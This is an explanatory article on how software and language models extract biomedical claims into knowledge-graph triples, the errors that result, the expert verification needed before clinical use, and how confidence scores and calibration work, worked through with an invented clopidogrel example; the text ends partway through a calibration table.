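# Human expert verification of AI-extracted biomedical claims before clinical use

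## What is an AI-extracted biomedical claim, and how does it reach a patient?

Biomedical claim extraction uses software to turn sentences in medical papers, drug leaflets and patient records into short structured statements that other software can search and combine. Each extracted claim describes one relationship between biomedical entities, and most systems store it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (aspirin, treats, headache). A knowledge graph is a database of these triples, with the entities as nodes and the relationships as links. Clinicians see these claims indirectly, through search tools, genetic reports, chatbots and prescribing software.

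Developers extract claims by machine because nobody can read the whole literature. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, covered more than 37 million articles in May 2024. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there are about 100 to 200 full-time professional biocurators worldwide, who read papers and enter checked facts into biological databases.

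In expert verification, a person with training in the relevant field compares a claim with its source and with the wider evidence, and records a decision. People disagree about how much verification is needed before clinical use, largely because they disagree about what happens to a claim between the original sentence and the patient.

### From a sentence to a triple

This invented sentence could appear in a trial report: "Among stent patients with CYP2C19 loss-of-function variants, stent thrombosis was more frequent on clopidogrel than on prasugrel." A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a coronary artery open, and stent thrombosis is a blood clot inside it. Clopidogrel and prasugrel are antiplatelet drugs prescribed to prevent such clots. Clopidogrel works only after the liver converts it to an active form, mostly through the enzyme CYP2C19. Loss-of-function variants of the CYP2C19 gene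 reduce or stop that conversion.

Extraction begins with finding the names, a step called named entity recognition. To build a knowledge graph from about 10 million PubMed abstracts, *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used PubTator3, a tool that marks genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines. In the invented sentence, such a tool would mark one gene, two drugs and one disease.

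The system then maps each name to a standard identifier. Wood and colleagues divide this work into normalization, which reduces different names to one form ("p53" and "LFS1" both become "TP53"), and grounding, which links that form to an entry in a reference database. As a result, "Plavix" and "clopidogrel" end up at the same node. Some systems now use a language model for this mapping. *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs for biomedical research* uses a similarity search to propose five candidate terms from MeSH, the standard vocabulary of medical subject headings, or from the protein database UniProt, and GPT-4o mini picks the best fit. If the choice is wrong, every later step uses the wrong drug or gene.

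Next the system names the relation between two of the marked things. SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, does this with grammatical rules and a set of permitted combinations, and its output fills SemMedDB, a database of about 129 million triples. Ming, Zhang and Kilicoglu (2024), in *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, illustrate the program with a sentence about preterm lambs in which endotoxin, a bacterial toxin, induced lung inflammation. SemRep turned it into (endotoxins, causes, pneumonia), with an identifier for each of the two terms but no mention of lambs. Zhang and colleagues instead gave a language model the abstract, the marked names and a list of 12 permitted relations, among them "cause", "prevent", "treat" and "compare". Either kind of system has to fit "more frequent on clopidogrel" into one label between one drug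 and one disease, and could easily return (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis).

The extracted triples are then merged. Zhang and colleagues started with 8.9 million triples and ended with just under 3 million. Their system combines repeated triples into one, raising its confidence score each time, and allows only one relation between any two things. Where two papers give different relations, a language model chooses which to keep. This rule matters for clopidogrel because doctors prescribe the drug to prevent stent thrombosis, and papers report that it does. A graph built this way could keep only one of "causes" and "prevents" between the drug and the condition.

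Finally, the system records where the claim came from. Zhang and colleagues attach a date and the PubMed number of each supporting abstract. Biocurators often want more, and Wood and colleagues describe tools that also keep the text span, the exact words behind the claim, so a curator can check the claim without searching through the paper.

### What the triple leaves out

The invented triple omits the subgroup and the comparator. The finding concerned carriers of certain variants, and most stent patients in many countries are not carriers. It also compared clopidogrel with prasugrel, so clopidogrel could still be far better than no drug. A prescriber who saw only "clopidogrel causes stent thrombosis" might stop the drug in a patient with a new stent, which would remove protection against that clot. Another might switch every stent patient to prasugrel, including non-carriers, who would face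 a higher risk of bleeding for little or no benefit.

In *CondRelBench*, Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the loss of the subgroup "relation overgeneralization". Their example comes from a study in which having two or more children was associated with lower breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. An extractor that drops the mutation produces a claim about all women. Anuyah and colleagues therefore write claims in the form (E₁, R, E₂ | C), where E₁ and E₂ are the two things, R is the relation and C is the condition under which it holds. The extraction prompt in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) likewise attaches a list of conditions, such as "during pregnancy", to every claim. Extraction can also lose the size of an effect. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) criticizes triples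 in general for carrying very little information about quantity, qualification and context. The clopidogrel triple, for example, doesn't show whether the difference was a tenth or threefold.

Storing a condition with the triple would preserve the subgroup. The comparator is harder to preserve, because a comparison involves two drugs and an outcome, and a triple holds only two entities. SemRep has comparative relations such as "higher than", but Ming and colleagues excluded these and all negated relations from the classifier they trained to extend it, because they had too few examples. A system could also store (clopidogrel, compared with, prasugrel) and (CYP2C19, associated with, stent thrombosis) next to the causal triple, but apart from a shared PubMed number, nothing would mark the three as parts of one finding.

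### How a stored claim reaches care

Drug interaction alerts are probably the most familiar route. Prescribing software compares the drugs on a patient's list with a table of known interactions and warns the prescriber when it finds a match. Clopidogrel and omeprazole, a drug against stomach acid, are a likely entry because omeprazole inhibits CYP2C19, as Dello Russo, Frater and colleagues note in *CYP2C19 genotype testing for clopidogrel* (2025), a UK guideline. An editor who reads the source can add an extracted claim to the table, or software can import it automatically, and the prescriber may see the same warning either way.

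In variant interpretation, where a laboratory works out what a patient's genetic variant means for disease or drug response, people may check an extracted claim at several points. In *PGxMine*, Lever, Barbarino and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to find sentences that link a variant to a drug, and passed the results to the curators of PharmGKB, a database of genetic effects on drug response. The curators examined the 100 top-ranked associations that PharmGKB lacked and found that 57 led directly to at least one paper worth curating. *PAnno*, an annotation tool for clinical genetic tests, draws on PharmGKB. Its developers reviewed the prescribing recommendations by hand and included only associations from the four highest of PharmGKB's six evidence levels. On this path, a trained curator would read the clopidogrel sentence and would very likely notice the missing subgroup.

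*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for variants that may cause disease. The pipeline collects laboratory experiments on a variant and writes a report for a curator. In tests, the models could not match the variant in a paper to the variant under review in 26 to 30 percent of cases. The pipeline then returns "not clear", because a finding attached to the wrong variant could mislead a diagnosis.

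Medical chatbots can use extracted claims through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up triples related to a user's question and adds them to the language model's prompt. Nobody reads the retrieved triples before the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with their graph, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo on MedQA-US, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 59.9 to 68.3 percent. Two annotators had earlier examined 2,767 of the 8.9 million extracted triples, or about 3 in every 10,000. Zhang and colleagues call exhaustive expert review infeasible and present the graph as research infrastructure that cannot replace clinical evidence.

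Evidence summaries present extracted claims as prose. RNAcentral, a research database of RNA molecules, offers more than 4,600 summaries that GPT-4 wrote from sentences in papers. According to Wood and colleagues, the model also checks each summary against those sentences. If a clinical tool worked this way, the reader could be the first person to check a summary.

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations for a patient's care. It can combine claims from the literature with claims from the patient's own record. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* describes using language models to turn clinical notes and radiology reports into structured data for decision support and health records. Dello Russo and colleagues recommend that clinicians record a patient's CYP2C19 status in structured form, ideally as a SNOMED CT code, a standard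 code for clinical findings. A rule could then match that code to a stored claim about clopidogrel. Zhang and colleagues list mapping their graph to such codes among the steps that remain before any clinical use. The clinician sees the final recommendation but may not have the source sentence or the time to find it.

### Faithful, true and applicable

A checker reviewing the extracted claim (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis) has to ask whether it is faithful to its source, true, and applicable to the patient. Each question requires different evidence.

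A claim is faithful if it matches what its source text states. To judge this, the checker needs the source, preferably with the supporting words marked. The clopidogrel triple is unfaithful because the source sentence compared two drugs in a subgroup and did not evaluate clopidogrel in general. Under the scheme of Anuyah and colleagues, a claim that has lost its condition counts as "not enough evidence", not as a contradiction, because the text gives no information about people who don't meet the condition. An abstract may not provide enough information to check a claim. Zhang and colleagues, who used only abstracts, acknowledge that full papers often contain the doses and subgroup analyses.

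A claim is true if the whole body of evidence supports it, not just one paper. To judge this, the checker needs other trials and reviews, and the skill to read them. *Interaction of CYP2C19 with the effect of clopidogrel in secondary prevention* (Kremers, van den Biggelaar and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 randomized trials with 35,189 genotyped patients. Its outcome was major cardiovascular events, a composite that includes stroke, heart attack and vascular death. In patients with cardiovascular disease, the odds of an event on clopidogrel were 1.68 times the odds on prasugrel among carriers and 1.01 times among non-carriers. This supports the invented sentence, but only indirectly, because the composite is broader than stent thrombosis. Only two of the trials, with 3,716 patients, contributed to this comparison.

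The same analysis counts against the triple. When added to aspirin, clopidogrel had an odds ratio against placebo of 0.70 in non-carriers and 0.84 in carriers, although the confidence interval for carriers (0.70 to 1.02) just includes no effect. Carriers seem to benefit less from the drug, but these figures don't suggest that it gives them clots. For stent thrombosis, *Reduced number of cardiovascular events and increased cost-effectiveness by genotype-guided antiplatelet therapy* cites rates of 2.7 percent in carriers of the variant CYP2C19*2 and 0.8 percent in non-carriers. Because those rates compare carriers with non-carriers, they can't show how clopidogrel compares with prasugrel.

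A claim is applicable if it is true and holds for the patient and the decision at hand, so the checker needs information about the patient. Dello Russo and colleagues advise the standard dose of clopidogrel for people with normal CYP2C19 function and other drugs for people with reduced or absent function. By their figures, the second group makes up just under 30 percent of people of European ancestry and just under 60 percent of people of East Asian ancestry. The choice of drug also depends on medical history and other medicines. A carrier of a reduced-function variant who has had a stroke should not take prasugrel, and a non-carrier on omeprazole may convert clopidogrel poorly to its active form. For patients who have bypass surgery, *Patient-centred anti-platelet therapy following coronary artery bypass graft surgery* calls the applicability of genotype-guided treatment uncertain, because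 nearly all the evidence comes from patients who had artery-opening procedures through a catheter. The prescriber may not know the genotype. *Evaluation of race and ethnicity disparities in outcome studies* points out that the US boxed warning on clopidogrel, which concerns people with the poorest CYP2C19 function, does not require a test.

A claim can be true without being faithful to its source. If the system had extracted (clopidogrel, prevents, stent thrombosis) from the invented sentence, the claim would be true but unfaithful, because the sentence doesn't compare taking the drug with leaving it out. A claim can also be faithful but false if it accurately repeats a paper's mistake. In *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew on a meeting held under a US National Institutes of Health working group. They want validation to cover whether a relation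 exists, how strong the evidence is, and its context, and they call human involvement critical for triples that language models produce.

### Precision, recall and kappa

Evaluations of extraction systems mostly measure faithfulness, using precision and recall. Suppose ten abstracts contain 100 claims, and a system extracts 80 triples, 60 of them correct. Precision is the share of extracted triples that are correct, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the claims in the text that the system extracted correctly, 60/100 = 0.60. The database would then contain 20 wrong triples and lack 40 of the claims. Ming and colleagues cite a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.42 for SemRep. Even with a precision of 1.0, the extracted claims could still be false or not apply to a particular patient.

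Developers can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. Lever and colleagues set a strict threshold for their two classifiers, which gave precision of 71.4 and 84.5 percent but recall of only 11.2 and 39 percent. Ming and colleagues' classifier reached 81 percent recall with 62 percent precision. The better balance depends on whether someone checks the triples before they are used. A curator can throw out wrong triples but cannot recover claims the classifier missed, so recall matters more when a curator reviews the output. If a chatbot retrieves triples nobody has read, wrong triples are a bigger problem than missing ones.

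Somebody has to decide which triples are correct, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose two experts check 100 triples. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90, so pₒ = 0.90. Each accepts 90 percent overall, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If they had instead both accepted 45 and both rejected 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa is lower in the first case because the experts agree so little on the rare wrong triples, which the check is meant to find.

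## How often are extracted claims wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for extracted claims range from under 3 percent to more than 60 percent, even among capable language models. Much of this variation comes from differences in the text, the task and the scoring. A rate means little unless you know the model and the standard the raters applied.

### SemRep and SemMedDB

Work on SemRep, the rule-based program behind SemMedDB, began around 2000. Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, tested it on 500 random sentences from PubMed abstracts, in which annotators had marked 1,371 relations. Precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.34 when both concepts and the relation had to match the annotations exactly. Precision rose to 0.69 and recall to 0.42 when the scoring accepted interchangeable concepts and allowed for mistakes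 in the annotations. Even with this looser scoring, about three in ten of the relations SemRep extracted were wrong, and it missed more than half of the relations in the sentences.

Kilicoglu and colleagues found that the largest single source of SemRep's errors, at 26.9 percent, was the step that finds names and maps them to standard concepts. Picking the wrong subject or object caused 14 percent, and mishandling the word that signals a relation caused 12.5 percent. The medical thesaurus SemRep uses contributes to the mapping errors. It lists "influenza" as a synonym for both the influenza vaccine and the disease, and unless blocked, the ordinary word "best" could map to an inherited eye disease.

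The same program, with no changes to its software, had much higher precision on a narrower task. On 500 abstracts annotated only for diseases that chemicals cause, its precision was 0.90, but its recall fell to 0.24.

Researchers still build on SemRep's output. In *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia*, Sankar, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) searched the 2024 release of SemMedDB, SemRep's database, for drugs that might help in this form of bone marrow failure. They compared the links they found with curated databases and call the resulting candidates exploratory. Kilicoglu and colleagues list clinical decision making and guideline development among the uses of SemRep and SemMedDB.

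### MedKGent

Zhang and colleagues describe the MedKGent graph as the largest medical knowledge graph built with a language model. It draws on 10 million abstracts from 1975 to 2023. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, processed each abstract 50 times, and the system kept the triples that appeared in most of the runs. Only about 35 percent of the abstracts yielded any of the 8.9 million triples that the system merged into the graph.

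Zhang and colleagues had two other models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, grade 83,438 triples from a random 1 percent of the productive abstracts. The scale had four steps, and both "correct" and "likely correct" counted as valid. GPT-4.1 rated 85.4 percent of the triples valid and DeepSeek-v3 88.1 percent. The two human annotators, who had PhD-level training in medicine and computer science, each rated more than 86 percent of their 2,767 triples valid.

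The two models graded 12 to 15 percent of the triples as invalid. At that rate, between 1.06 and 1.30 million of the 8.9 million triples are wrong. The number of errors in the finished graph is harder to estimate because the models graded triples from before the merge. If errors survived the merge at the same rate as correct claims, the graph would contain roughly 350,000 to 430,000 of them.

The share of invalid triples could also be higher in the final graph that a chatbot searches, so we can't assume the 12 to 15 percent figure applies there. When the system merges repeats, a correct claim that appears in 20 papers becomes one entry, while a misreading found in only one abstract keeps its own entry. If every invalid triple were unique and the merge dropped none, invalid triples would make up 36 to 44 percent of the final graph. The real share is probably well below that, since models repeat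 some misreadings and the merge discards some triples.

The graders compared each triple only with its abstract, so all of these figures measure faithfulness and not truth.

### Results with other models

Part of the measured error in other tests is disagreement about labels. *RELATE* (Olasunkanmi, Satusky and colleagues, 2025) takes relations that another system has already extracted in free wording, such as "decreases transporting activities of", and uses Google's medical model MedGemma 27B to assign each one a standard label. On ChemProt, a test set of relations between chemicals and proteins, RELATE picked the exact label out of nine in 52 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the same model without RELATE's search step. Many of the misses were close, such as "agonist" for "modulator", and counting these as correct raises the figure to about 70 to 80 percent. These figures measure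 only the labeling step, not the precision of a whole extraction system.

Mismatched labels also explain some low scores in 2026. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues gave models 75 abstracts from BioRED, an annotated collection, with the names already marked. Gemini 3 Pro reached a precision of 38 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in its standard mode, 33 percent. Among the errors, the researchers found many correct relations in the wrong words, such as "results in" where BioRED uses "positive correlation". *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for gemma-4-31B-it, which often used a specific label such as "bind" where the annotators had used a general one. A clinician might not mind the difference, but software that searches for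 one exact label would miss the claim.

Scores are much higher when experts judge only whether a triple is correct. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and moonshot-v1-8k on 9,978 abstracts about a class of cancer drugs. Experts accepted 138 of 151 sampled triples (91 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 95 percent). In *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.90 for DeepSeek V3.2-Exp on 200 abstracts about lifestyle and chronic disease.

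The surrounding software matters as well as the model. *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could identify which chemicals caused or treated which diseases in 200 abstracts. With a plain prompt, all three models had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 50 percent. GPT-4 reached 87 percent when a separate program supplied the names and a further step merged synonyms, which suggests that language models, like SemRep, have difficulty with names. GPT-4 had also helped to annotate the test set, so its score may be inflated.

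Other tests used whole papers. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 406 articles about the genetics of congenital heart disease. Grok-4 filled in 97.6 percent of the fields correctly, GPT-5 94.0 percent and GPT-4o 87.7 percent. Gene symbols were the easiest field. Descriptions of the heart defects were harder, and the models tended to report very common defects too often. All the articles were already known to link a gene with the disease, so the main test didn't measure how often a model would invent a link.

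In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models extracted study details, rather than relations, from 43 psychology papers. Claude 4.6 Opus got 91.3 percent right, GPT-5.2 88.7 percent and GPT-5 mini 79.6 percent. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 98 percent for the sample size, which papers state outright, and 73 percent for the software used to estimate the statistical networks. Some apparent model errors were errors in the human reference. The researchers reread the papers for 65 entries where most models disagreed with the reference, and they corrected it in about three in ten cases.

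AI models have more trouble judging a study than extracting information from it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test on 24 papers about whether a virus contributes to breast cancer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more lenient, and often marked a paper as meeting a criterion for causation when the experts had not. The models rarely invented content. Their most persistent weaknesses were appraising a study's methods and spotting contradictions within a paper.

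Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the rates may overstate the errors of the best current systems. However, a database retains errors made by the model used to fill it, and the MedKGent graph comes from a model released in 2024.

### Types of error

Some extracted claims are wrong because the system missed a negation. In the test by Assi and colleagues, a sentence saying that metformin was not recommended for certain patients became (metformin, treats, patients). Negated claims often don't contain the word "not". Olasunkanmi and colleagues found 77 negated claims in 2,400 abstracts from a program on opioid addiction and pain, including one that something "remained impaired despite treatment". *Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026) lists negation as a probable source of the errors that remained after fine-tuning Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old model.

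The choice of relation labels can make this worse. SemRep has negated relations, so it can store the finding that a substance did not affect cell growth. None of MedKGent's 12 relations means "does not treat"; "Negative correlate" means that one thing goes down as the other goes up. If a drug fails in a trial, MedKGent's graph has to record the result under another relation or omit it.

A system can get the direction of a relationship wrong by swapping cause and effect or turning a harm into a benefit. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), which covers Qwen2.5-C-32B-I and other models, reports that cause and effect were swapped in about 4 percent of results. Chen and colleagues give a clinical example in which warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, caused bleeding that doctors controlled by stopping the drug. The model concluded that stopping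 warfarin had caused the bleeding.

Some extracted claims state speculation as fact. Authors often write that two drugs "may potentially interact", and Assi and colleagues found that models frequently recorded a definite association from such sentences. The triple format makes this error more likely because it holds only a subject, a relation and an object, with no place for "may".

**Extracted claims can lose the population, dose or severity.** One sentence in Chen and colleagues' study reported that warfarin caused massive calcium deposits in the arteries of 20-day-old rats and milder deposits in 42-day-old rats. The models didn't record the effect of age. In another case, they reduced "transient anuria", a temporary stop in urine production, to "anuria". Extracted claims can also omit dosing details. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis once a week, and patients have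 died after taking it daily by mistake. The triple (methotrexate, treats, rheumatoid arthritis) is correct but leaves out the weekly interval.

Some extracted claims name the wrong entity. Assi and colleagues describe a claim about a particular statin that was extracted from a passage about statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, even though the passage did not mention that drug. The reverse mistake would apply a finding about one drug to its whole class. *BioMedGraphica*, a paper on a platform for biomedical graphs, reports that ChatGPT-5 linked a raised white blood cell count to a misidentified drug. *GeneReL*, which describes a database of gene regulation, reports that its software could not match the genes to standard names in 49.3 percent of extracted interactions and sent these to human reviewers.

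Missing relations were by far the largest error category in the causal benchmark, at 35.7 percent. The choice of model affects what goes missing. From the same abstracts, Xie and colleagues extracted 45,957 triples with DeepSeek-V3 but only 20,122 with Qwen2.5-32B. For every pair of models, the two graphs shared between 6 and 11 percent of their combined links. Differences in naming probably explain part of this low overlap, but experts accepted most of the sampled triples, so each model must also have missed many correct claims that another found.

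Some omissions happen before extraction starts. *BioTriplex*, a paper on a collection of annotated full-text articles, notes that abstracts of drug trials often leave out harms reported in the full text. A system that reads only abstracts will collect a drug's benefits more completely than its harms, even if it makes no mistakes.

### Which errors are dangerous, and which are visible

How dangerous an error is depends on what the claim would lead a prescriber to do. Negation and direction errors are among the worst when they concern whether a drug helps or harms, because they reverse the advice. A doctor who believed that stopping warfarin caused the bleeding might keep giving it to a bleeding patient. Omitting the population or dose can do as much damage, because the claim is still correct for some patients and looks familiar. Speculation stated as fact more often leads to needless warnings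 or to avoiding a useful drug, but it is dangerous when the speculation is that a treatment works.

A reviewer who sees only the triple can catch absurd errors. Few clinicians would accept (pneumonia, causes, endotoxins), or a link to an eye disease that was extracted from the word "best". But many reversed triples look plausible. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, and kidney disease raises blood pressure, so a triple that swapped the two would look as reasonable as the correct one. A wrong drug from the right class would also look plausible.

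A triple alone does not show whether the source negated the claim, speculated about it or limited it to certain conditions. The reader needs the source sentence, and perhaps the paper's methods section if the missing condition is a population or dose. Omitted claims are harder to detect because there is no triple to check. If an interaction checker lacks an entry for two drugs, the prescriber sees no warning and may take that as a sign that the combination is safe. To find omissions, someone has to read the source independently or compare the database with another one.

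### Retracted, outdated and contradicted studies

Even a perfect extractor would reproduce errors in the papers it reads. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and the journal retracted it in 2010. Before the retraction, an extractor could have turned the abstract into a triple, and a rater who checked the triple against the abstract might well have marked it valid.

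PubMed labels retracted papers, so developers can easily exclude them when they build a database. Zhang and colleagues describe filters for length, date and irregular content, but a retracted paper with an ordinary abstract would probably pass all of these. Filtering once isn't enough, because a paper can be retracted years after its claims are extracted. If the database stores PubMed numbers, developers can regularly check them against new retractions. They then have to decide what to do with claims that rest partly on a retracted paper, including how far to lower any confidence score that the paper had raised.

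Outdated findings are harder to filter because nobody retracts them. In the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies linked hormone therapy after menopause to less coronary heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, reported more coronary events in women taking estrogen plus progestin than in those taking a placebo. The older abstracts still accurately describe what the studies found, and MedKGent's date range covers both periods. Its graph stores the date of the latest paper behind each claim, which helps, but a new paper that merely repeats an old belief would update that date. Kang and colleagues used only papers from 2014 to 2024 and excluded animal studies, which removes many superseded findings but also some older evidence that still holds.

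An extractor usually reads one paper at a time, so it can miss studies that contradict that paper. Software can search for opposing evidence afterwards, but the usual methods are poor at it. They turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. Sahoo and Sasidharan (2026) found in *Negation is Not Semantic* that this method could not separate a statement from its denial. Their more elaborate versions had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023 for contradicting passages, where 1 would mean that the right passage always came first.

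The way a database stores claims can also hide disagreement between papers. MedKGent keeps only one relation between any two entities and lists the PubMed IDs of only the papers that support it. A checker who read every listed paper would find no sign of the disagreement.

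## What does a confidence score say about a claim?

A confidence score is a system's numerical estimate of how likely an extracted claim is to be correct. Developers use the scores to decide which claims a person should read and to discard doubtful ones. Most scores come from the behavior of the extraction model, so at best they show how likely a claim is to be faithful to its source, and a false claim can have a high score.

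### How systems produce the scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. An extracted name or claim usually takes several tokens, so developers have to combine their probabilities. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used the geometric mean, which one improbable token lowers more than it lowers the ordinary mean. If the three tokens of a drug name have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the ordinary mean is 0.76 and the geometric mean is 0.66.

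The formula used to compute confidence scores can change a study's conclusions. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compared BioMistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on text from PubMed abstracts. Switching between summing and averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities changed which model's scores looked more trustworthy, but hardly changed accuracy.

A token probability measures how strongly the model favored one wording over the alternatives. It usefully drops when the model is split between two drug names, but it also drops when two wordings would be equally correct, such as "reduces" and "inhibits". It can stay high even when the model misreads a sentence. Some companies don't release these probabilities, so Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence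 in Answering Medical Questions*.

Developers can also ask the model to rate its own answer. Bentegeac and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Typical ratings ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, mostly in multiples of five, whether the answers were right or wrong. The model generates this number as it generates any other text, and the researchers suggest that it may be imitating how people write about certainty. A stated score can't reflect a mistake that the model doesn't notice when asked. It can also differ widely from the same model's token probabilities. In one test in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 97 percent, while the average based on its token probabilities for the same answers was 28 percent.

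MedKGent extracts triples from each abstract 50 times and scores each triple by the share of runs in which it appears. Zhang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0.7 so that the runs would differ. A triple that appears in 45 of the 50 runs scores 0.9. The system rounds scores down to the nearest 0.05 and discards triples below 0.6.

This frequency measures how stable the model's reading is. Guesses tend to vary from run to run, so counting exposes many of them, but it doesn't expose a mistake the model makes every time. If all 50 runs turned the earlier sentence about clopidogrel into (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis), that unfaithful triple would score 1.0.

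*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model MedKGent uses, tended to give the same wrong answer in all five samples on hard specialist questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites earlier work in which repeated sampling did better than other confidence methods in medicine. In its own test, however, o1, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident as measured by repeated sampling.

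None of these methods gives any warning about a claim that the system failed to extract.

### MedKGent's rule for combining scores

When a triple turns up again in another abstract, MedKGent raises its score with this rule:

new score = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

Here s is the score already in the graph and s′ is the score from the new abstract. If s is the probability that a reading is right, then 1 − s is the probability that it is wrong, and the product (1 − s)(1 − s′) is the probability that both readings are wrong. For scores of 0.7 and 0.9, the new score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.97. A triple that scores 0.6, the lowest score the system keeps, in each of five abstracts ends up with a score of 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99.

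Multiplying the error probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one abstract doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. When one model reads related papers, its errors aren't independent. If it misreads a common phrase once, it will probably misread it again. The papers also overlap, since several may report the same trial and many more may open with the same sentence of accepted background. If five abstracts repeat the result of one flawed study, the rule counts that study five times.

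Even if the errors were independent and the starting scores accurate, 0.99 would only be the probability that at least one of the five abstracts states the claim. Contrary evidence never lowers the score. If a new abstract gives a conflicting relation and the system keeps the old one, the old relation's score does not change. An abstract that reports finding no relation also has no effect.

*Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale* shows how repetition can mislead. It describes INDRA, a system that combines the output of several text-mining programs. One of them, Sparser, extracted from ten publications the claim that the enzyme MAOA binds the enzyme MAOB. All ten extractions were wrong because the papers reported a statistical association, and Sparser took "association" to mean physical binding. Under MedKGent's rule, ten extractions scored at 0.6 each would give this claim a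 score of 0.9999.

Two biomedical scientists with PhDs checked a sample of INDRA's claims against the source passages. For Reach, another of the programs, 57 of 119 claims found in a single passage were correct (48 percent), compared with 20 of 24 claims found in ten passages (83 percent). Repetition is therefore evidence that a claim is correct, but much weaker evidence than the rule implies. If errors were independent, ten passages with a 48 percent chance of being read correctly would have given a score above 0.99.

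INDRA's own formula separates random errors, which repetition tends to expose, from systematic errors, which it doesn't:

P(wrong after k sightings) = e_syst + (1 − e_syst) × e_randᵏ

Suppose that the systematic error rate is 10 percent and the random error rate is one third. A claim seen once is wrong 40 percent of the time, which matches a MedKGent score of 0.6. After five sightings it is still wrong 10.4 percent of the time, so an accurate score would be 0.90 instead of 0.99. More sightings would not bring the error rate below 10 percent.

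Many triples in the finished MedKGent graph have scores of 0.95 or more. Zhang and colleagues attribute these high scores to repetition and regard them as a sign that the graph is reliable. However, the rule would produce the same scores if many of the repeated triples were repeated misreadings. The researchers also list calibration as future work.

### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the claims are correct. Nine in ten claims with a score of 0.9 should be correct, and six in ten of those with a score of 0.6. A model is overconfident if its scores are higher than its accuracy and underconfident if they are lower.

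The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the claims into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

This table works through an invented set of 1,000 extracted claims.

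| Average score in bin | Claims | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 234 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
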